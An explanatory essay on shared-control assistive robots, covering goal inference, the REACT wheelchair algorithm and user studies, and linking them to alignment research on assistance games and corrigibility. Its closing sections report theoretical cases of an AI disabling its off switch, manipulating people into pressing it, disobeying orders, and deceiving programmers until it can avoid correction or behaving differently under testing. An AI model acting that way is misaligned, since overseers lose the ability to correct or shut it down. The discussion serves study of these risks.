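All of these goal-inference methods start from a list of possible goals. Jain and Argall assume that the list is "known at runtime to both user and robot". Suppose instead that the user wants a spoon lying beyond cup A, but the software's list contains only the two cups. If the user sends "left" three times, the calculation is the same as before, so the software gives cup A a probability of 0.985 and takes 70% of the control.

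The same thing can happen when the commands favour neither cup. If the spoon lies straight ahead and the user makes small corrections to both sides, two lefts and a right still give A a probability of 0.8. Bayes' rule compares the listed goals with one another, so it can strongly favour one of them even when none explains the commands well. More evidence does not raise the probability of a goal left off the list, because that probability starts at zero and multiplying it by anything leaves it at zero.

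Adding "something else" to the list only partly helps. If its starting probability is 0.2 and each cup's is 0.4, and a user who wants something else is assumed to send left and right equally often, three lefts put cup A at 0.88. That is still wrong if the user wants the spoon behind the cup. The new entry helps more when the commands don't look like a movement towards either cup. After three lefts and three rights, "something else" is the most likely explanation, at 0.49.

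Vision models can make the list much longer. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to recognise unfamiliar objects and interpret short stretches of a user's driving. It performed better than direct control and earlier forms of assistance, and users reported less mental effort. A model like this could add the spoon to the list and might give it a higher probability if a bowl of soup were nearby. It can still miss the user's goal, such as pushing the cup aside to reach a letter underneath.

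### The assistance game

The assistance game is a more general form of this problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues set it out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), with the person and the machine as two players who receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The reward depends on the state of the world s, the person's action a_H, the machine's action a_R, and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine has only probabilities for the values θ could take.

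Like assistance games, Argall's systems treat the goal as uncertain and the user's commands as evidence about it. Jain and Argall chose a fixed rule that turns confidence into a share of control, whereas in an assistance game the machine picks the action with the best expected result. Suppose that helping towards the right cup saves the user one unit of effort and helping towards the wrong one adds five. If the machine has a 0.81 probability of being right about the cup, the expected result of helping is 0.81 × 1 − 0.19 × 5, or about −0.1, so it should wait. At 0.985 the expected result is about +0.9, so it should help. In a version called the off-switch game, the same reasoning can lead a machine to let a person turn it off.

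The game also accounts for how people behave when they know a machine is learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a person who acts as if alone does not always teach the machine best, and that a less direct route can be worth taking if it makes the goal clearer. Gopinath and Argall's software had to elicit such informative commands itself, and some users did not go along with it.

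Both approaches are undermined when the person's true goal is missing from the possibilities the machine considers. The machine in an assistance game holds back because it is uncertain about θ, but if the true θ is not among the possibilities, evidence can make the machine certain of a wrong one. This matters more for human values than for cups. A designer can list most of the objects on a table, and the user can see within a second or two that the arm is going the wrong way, but nobody has a complete list of what people value. The game also assumes that the person knows θ, which may be false because people disagree, change their minds and are sometimes unsure what they want.

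Assistance games are also hard to solve, because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have. Until recently, researchers had solved them only in simple settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger game, where an assistant helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told what it should look like. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to update the probability of each one as Jain and Argall's method does. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and combined it with a planning method based on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

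The resulting assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and it reduced the number of actions human players needed to finish a building. The experiment shows that an assistance game does not need a short list of goals. But every goal in the experiment was an arrangement of blocks, so none included the wish of a player who enjoys building and would rather do it alone.

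## 2017 to 2026: Keeping the user in control of the machine

Someone who would rather do part of a task alone may want less help than the fastest setting gives. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let users set the amount of help themselves instead of trying to infer what each person wanted. Engineers usually tune such a system to minimise a stated quantity, such as time or effort. The researchers did not specify one, because comfort and satisfaction also matter and nobody can write an exact formula for them.

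Their robotic arm blended commands according to the machine's confidence, as in the rule described earlier. Users could change how soon the help began, how fast it grew and how large it could get. They asked for "more", "less" or "a little more", and an operator adjusted the settings to match. The 17 participants, 4 of whom had spinal cord injuries, first tried the arm with no assistance and with three preset levels of assistance. They then tuned the assistance for two tasks, reaching to grasp an object and reaching to scoop from a bowl.

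In 7 of the 34 rounds of tuning, participants settled on a level of assistance that made them slower than the maximum preset, which they had already tried. In 14 rounds, they switched control modes more often than at the maximum. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that some users gave up performance to keep control. These counts are weak evidence, since each average came from about three trials and chance could produce similar numbers. The changes participants made before their second task are stronger evidence. Uninjured participants reduced the assistance and performed worse, while injured participants increased it and got faster. The study included only four injured people, too few to estimate how common either choice would be among the arm's intended users.

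### Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences the *sense of agency*. Earlier research summarised in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* found that more robot autonomy improved task success but weakened this feeling.

Who controls the robot may matter more than how much it does alone. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to rate the control they would feel over four household robots. On a five-point scale, their statistical model predicts these ratings:

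| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user drives it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts alone | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, as its manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired professional drives it remotely | 1.4 |

For someone who trusted the professional, the last figure rose to 2.6. When the stakes were high, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies, participants mostly gave first place to the robot they drove themselves.

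The participants were all aged 18 to 34 and judged robots from written descriptions, without having used them. The taught robot was also described as letting the user take over with a controller, but the fully autonomous robot was not. The chance to intervene, rather than the teaching, may therefore explain some of the difference in how participants judged the two.

People can also feel in control without giving any commands. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) analysed comments from people who had tried two feeding robots. One used sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing and speech, and held back the next bite until the person was ready. The other adjusted its approach to the person's facial expressions and head movements. Among the relevant comments, 11 of 15 about the first robot and 13 of 15 about the second attributed a feeling of control to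 the robot's responsiveness. But one participant said the first robot sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing. Even a person who feels in control needs a way to stop the spoon when that happens.

### Safety without knowing the goal

Argall's laboratory also developed assistance that responds only to danger, whatever the user's goal, so the goal does not have to be on the software's list. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (2019), Broad, Murphey and Argall tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander, which tips over easily and has to avoid obstacles.

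Their software learned from data how the lander responds to its thrusters. It used this to compute, at each moment, a safe command that would keep the lander upright and away from obstacles without steering it to a destination. If the lander came too close to an obstacle, the software replaced the user's command with the safe one. Otherwise, it passed the user's command through if the two commands pointed in broadly the same direction, and blocked it if they pointed in opposing directions.

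Twenty people flew the lander in three settings, with and without this help. They completed 96.0% of assisted trials safely and 38.5% of unassisted ones. But the help slowed them down. In the simplest setting, successful flights averaged 27.0 seconds with help and 15.5 without.

Half the participants flew with assistance first. When they later flew alone, they succeeded on 46% of trials, compared with 34% for those who had started without help. In the hardest setting, a narrow passage, the figures were 18% and 0%. Broad and colleagues take this as evidence that assisted practice teaches skill. The difference might also come from practice of any kind, because the first group had already flown 30 more trials by then.

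The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the successful flights that the safety software had made possible. The network flew safely through the narrow passage with the software running but hit obstacles without it.

The later *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall) also aimed to improve safety without restricting what the user can do. The approach has spread beyond assistive machines to motor racing, where *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, including Gopinath, 2025) applies a safety filter designed to preserve human agency. Such software can work without a list of goals, but it needs a definition of danger. In the lander study, the researchers chose the critical distance to an obstacle by hand.

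### How REACT steers a wheelchair

The laboratory's most recent version runs on a real wheelchair. *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* (Loke, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes REACT, an algorithm built on LUCI, a commercial accessory that senses obstacles and drop-offs and slows the chair near them. LUCI divides the directions around the chair into eight zones and updates the limits on the user's commands in each zone ten times a second.

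REACT works on the user's current command and makes no attempt to infer a goal. Forty times a second, it goes through these steps:

1. It splits the command into a heading and a strength, and looks up LUCI's limit for that heading. It averages the last ten limits so that a noisy sensor reading does not trigger it.
2. If the command is within the limit, REACT passes it through unchanged. It also does so if the command is over the limit but the limit is still fairly high, in which case LUCI simply slows the chair.
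3. If the command is over the limit and the limit is very low, REACT considers 21 headings spread across 120°, centred on the user's own. The cut-off for "very low" rises with the chair's speed, so REACT steps in sooner when the chair is moving fast.
4. It scores each heading and sends the chair along the best one, at the user's chosen strength or that heading's limit, whichever is lower.

The score weighs safety against closeness to the user's heading:

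s = 1.25 × L − 50 × |h − h_user|

L is the limit for heading h, from 0 to 100, and the difference between headings is in radians. The paper's formula has a plus sign where this one has a minus. The plus sign would give higher scores to headings further from the user's direction, but the paper's text says that closer headings should score higher.

Suppose a user pushes straight ahead at a strength of 80. An obstacle has lowered the limit ahead to 10, but 30° to the left the limit is 60. Straight ahead scores 1.25 × 10, or 12.5. The left-hand heading scores 1.25 × 60 − 50 × 0.52, or about 49, so REACT steers the chair left at 60. LUCI alone would move it straight ahead at 10.

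The penalty is only about 52 points even at the edge of the range, 60° from the user's heading, and an extra 42 points on the limit are enough to outweigh it. Loke and colleagues say they chose weights that favour safety and that this can make the redirection more aggressive. The algorithm cannot distinguish a user who has not seen a table from one who wants to pull up to it.

Users therefore need a way to turn it off. A button on LUCI's dashboard temporarily overrides both LUCI and REACT, and a second control, on a tablet, turns off only REACT. Before the driving visits, each participant chose how the second control would work. With the manual toggle, REACT stayed on or off until the user changed it. With the opt-out, REACT was on by default, and a press turned it off for 30 seconds. The opt-out helps users who might forget to turn REACT back on, but anyone who wants it off for longer has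 to press again every 30 seconds. The researchers could also move both controls to external switches for people who could not reach the button or tablet.

### Four people try REACT

Four wheelchair users tried the system in a working hospital while other patients had therapy sessions around them. One had ALS and used a joystick, one had a spinal cord injury and used a sip-and-puff tube, and one had cerebral palsy with impaired vision and hearing and used a joystick. These three each completed three driving visits, repeating every task with no assistance, with LUCI, and with LUCI and REACT together. The fourth, who used a head array, completed only one driving visit because the study's chair could not meet his seating needs.

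The researchers counted collisions, drop-offs and emergency stops by staff as safety incidents. Clinical experts also scored each person's driving out of 100.

| | No assistance | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user: incidents | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| First user: driving score | 91.3 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| Second user: incidents | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| Second user: driving score | 84.0 | 88.9 | 96.0 |
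| Third user: incidents | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| Third user: driving score | 49.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |

Most of the improvement came from LUCI, which cut the total from 52 incidents to 16. Adding REACT cut it to 12. This clearly helped the second user, but the third did worse. Three people are too few to show who would benefit from redirection. One of the paper's authors works for LUCI Mobility, which makes LUCI.

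The third user rated his own performance at 92.0 with REACT, 89.3 with LUCI and 74.7 with no assistance. But his ratings of how often he would do the tasks in his own surroundings were lowest with REACT. The researchers suggest that unexpected turns disoriented him because of his impaired vision, and on his last visit he preferred a gentler setting.

On their final visits, the third and fourth users chose to drive up a van ramp, a task their caregivers normally do for them. Both said they were confident doing this only with the machine's assistance. A machine that takes over some of the steering can still make a person less dependent on others.

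### Corrigibility and the off switch

REACT cannot resist being turned off, because it chooses among 21 headings and none of them affects the off button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make the same point about simple machines in *Corrigibility*. They argue that the difficulty begins when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it.

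They ask four things of a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, people's attempts to change it or shut it down. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

Rewarding a system for shutting down does not easily achieve this. Suppose the system gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task and 2 for shutting down on command, and there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Its expected reward is 6. If it could disable the button for a penalty of 1, it would get 9, so it has an incentive to do so. If the reward for shutting down were 20 instead, the system would gain by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. Making the two rewards equal removes both incentives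 but also leaves the system with no reason to keep the button working.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach, based on the assistance game. A machine that is uncertain what a person wants can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the other two options, because the person stops the machine only when its action would be harmful.

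People make mistakes, which changes the result. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision at rate e:

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Deferring: 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better until the person's error rate, e, reaches 0.4, the machine's own chance of being wrong. A machine that estimated a 95% chance that its action was good would stop deferring to anyone who erred more than 5% of the time. Overconfidence is therefore dangerous, because it makes the machine keep going when it should stop.

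Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that if programmers misspecify the possible rewards, a machine can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. In a related objection, Soares and colleagues had argued that a machine uncertain about what satisfies people might learn that drugs do, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with an accurate model of their preferences can serve them better by occasionally disobeying. In simulations, however, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about could do worse than one that always obeyed. Including irrelevant features in the model was much safer than leaving out relevant ones, and made the robot more obedient.

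They also proposed a check for flaws in the robot's model. The robot obeys for an initial period and records how often its model would have led it to follow a person's first order. A sound model should nearly always have done so. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, in which case the robot continues to obey. Argall's goal-inference software, described earlier, had no such check and could assign high confidence to a cup when the user wanted a spoon.

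### Repairing a command or overriding it

The error rate in the off-switch game combines two problems that Argall's work separates. A person may make a bad decision, or the control interface may fail to convey a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not offer the child an off switch. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

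But a machine that detects only button presses could confuse the two. Suppose a user always judges correctly but slips on 30% of presses, and the machine estimates a 75% chance that its action is good. Acting at once is worth 5 and deferring to a single press is worth 4.5, so the machine would act without deferring. If it asked three times and followed the majority, the error rate would fall to about 22%, provided the slips were independent. Deferring would then be worth about 5.3, so the machine would defer to the user without any change to its goals.

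The laboratory's work on unintended commands attempts this kind of repair by estimating what the user meant to send. REACT, by contrast, may redirect a command that the user fully intended if following it looks dangerous. Repair based on a poor estimate can also override the user's intent, so the user needs a way to reject the result in both cases.

### When mistakes are harder to see

A wheelchair user can usually feel a wrong turn as it happens, but people overseeing a capable AI system may learn of a mistake much later. An off switch limits the damage only once a person or a monitoring system notices it.

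Testing a system before people rely on it can reveal some mistakes. REACT's output depends only on the user's command, the sensor limits and the chair's speed, so it cannot behave differently because it suspects a test. A more capable system might, and Soares and colleagues warn that a system whose goals differ from those its programmers intended could deceive them by pursuing the intended goals only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction.
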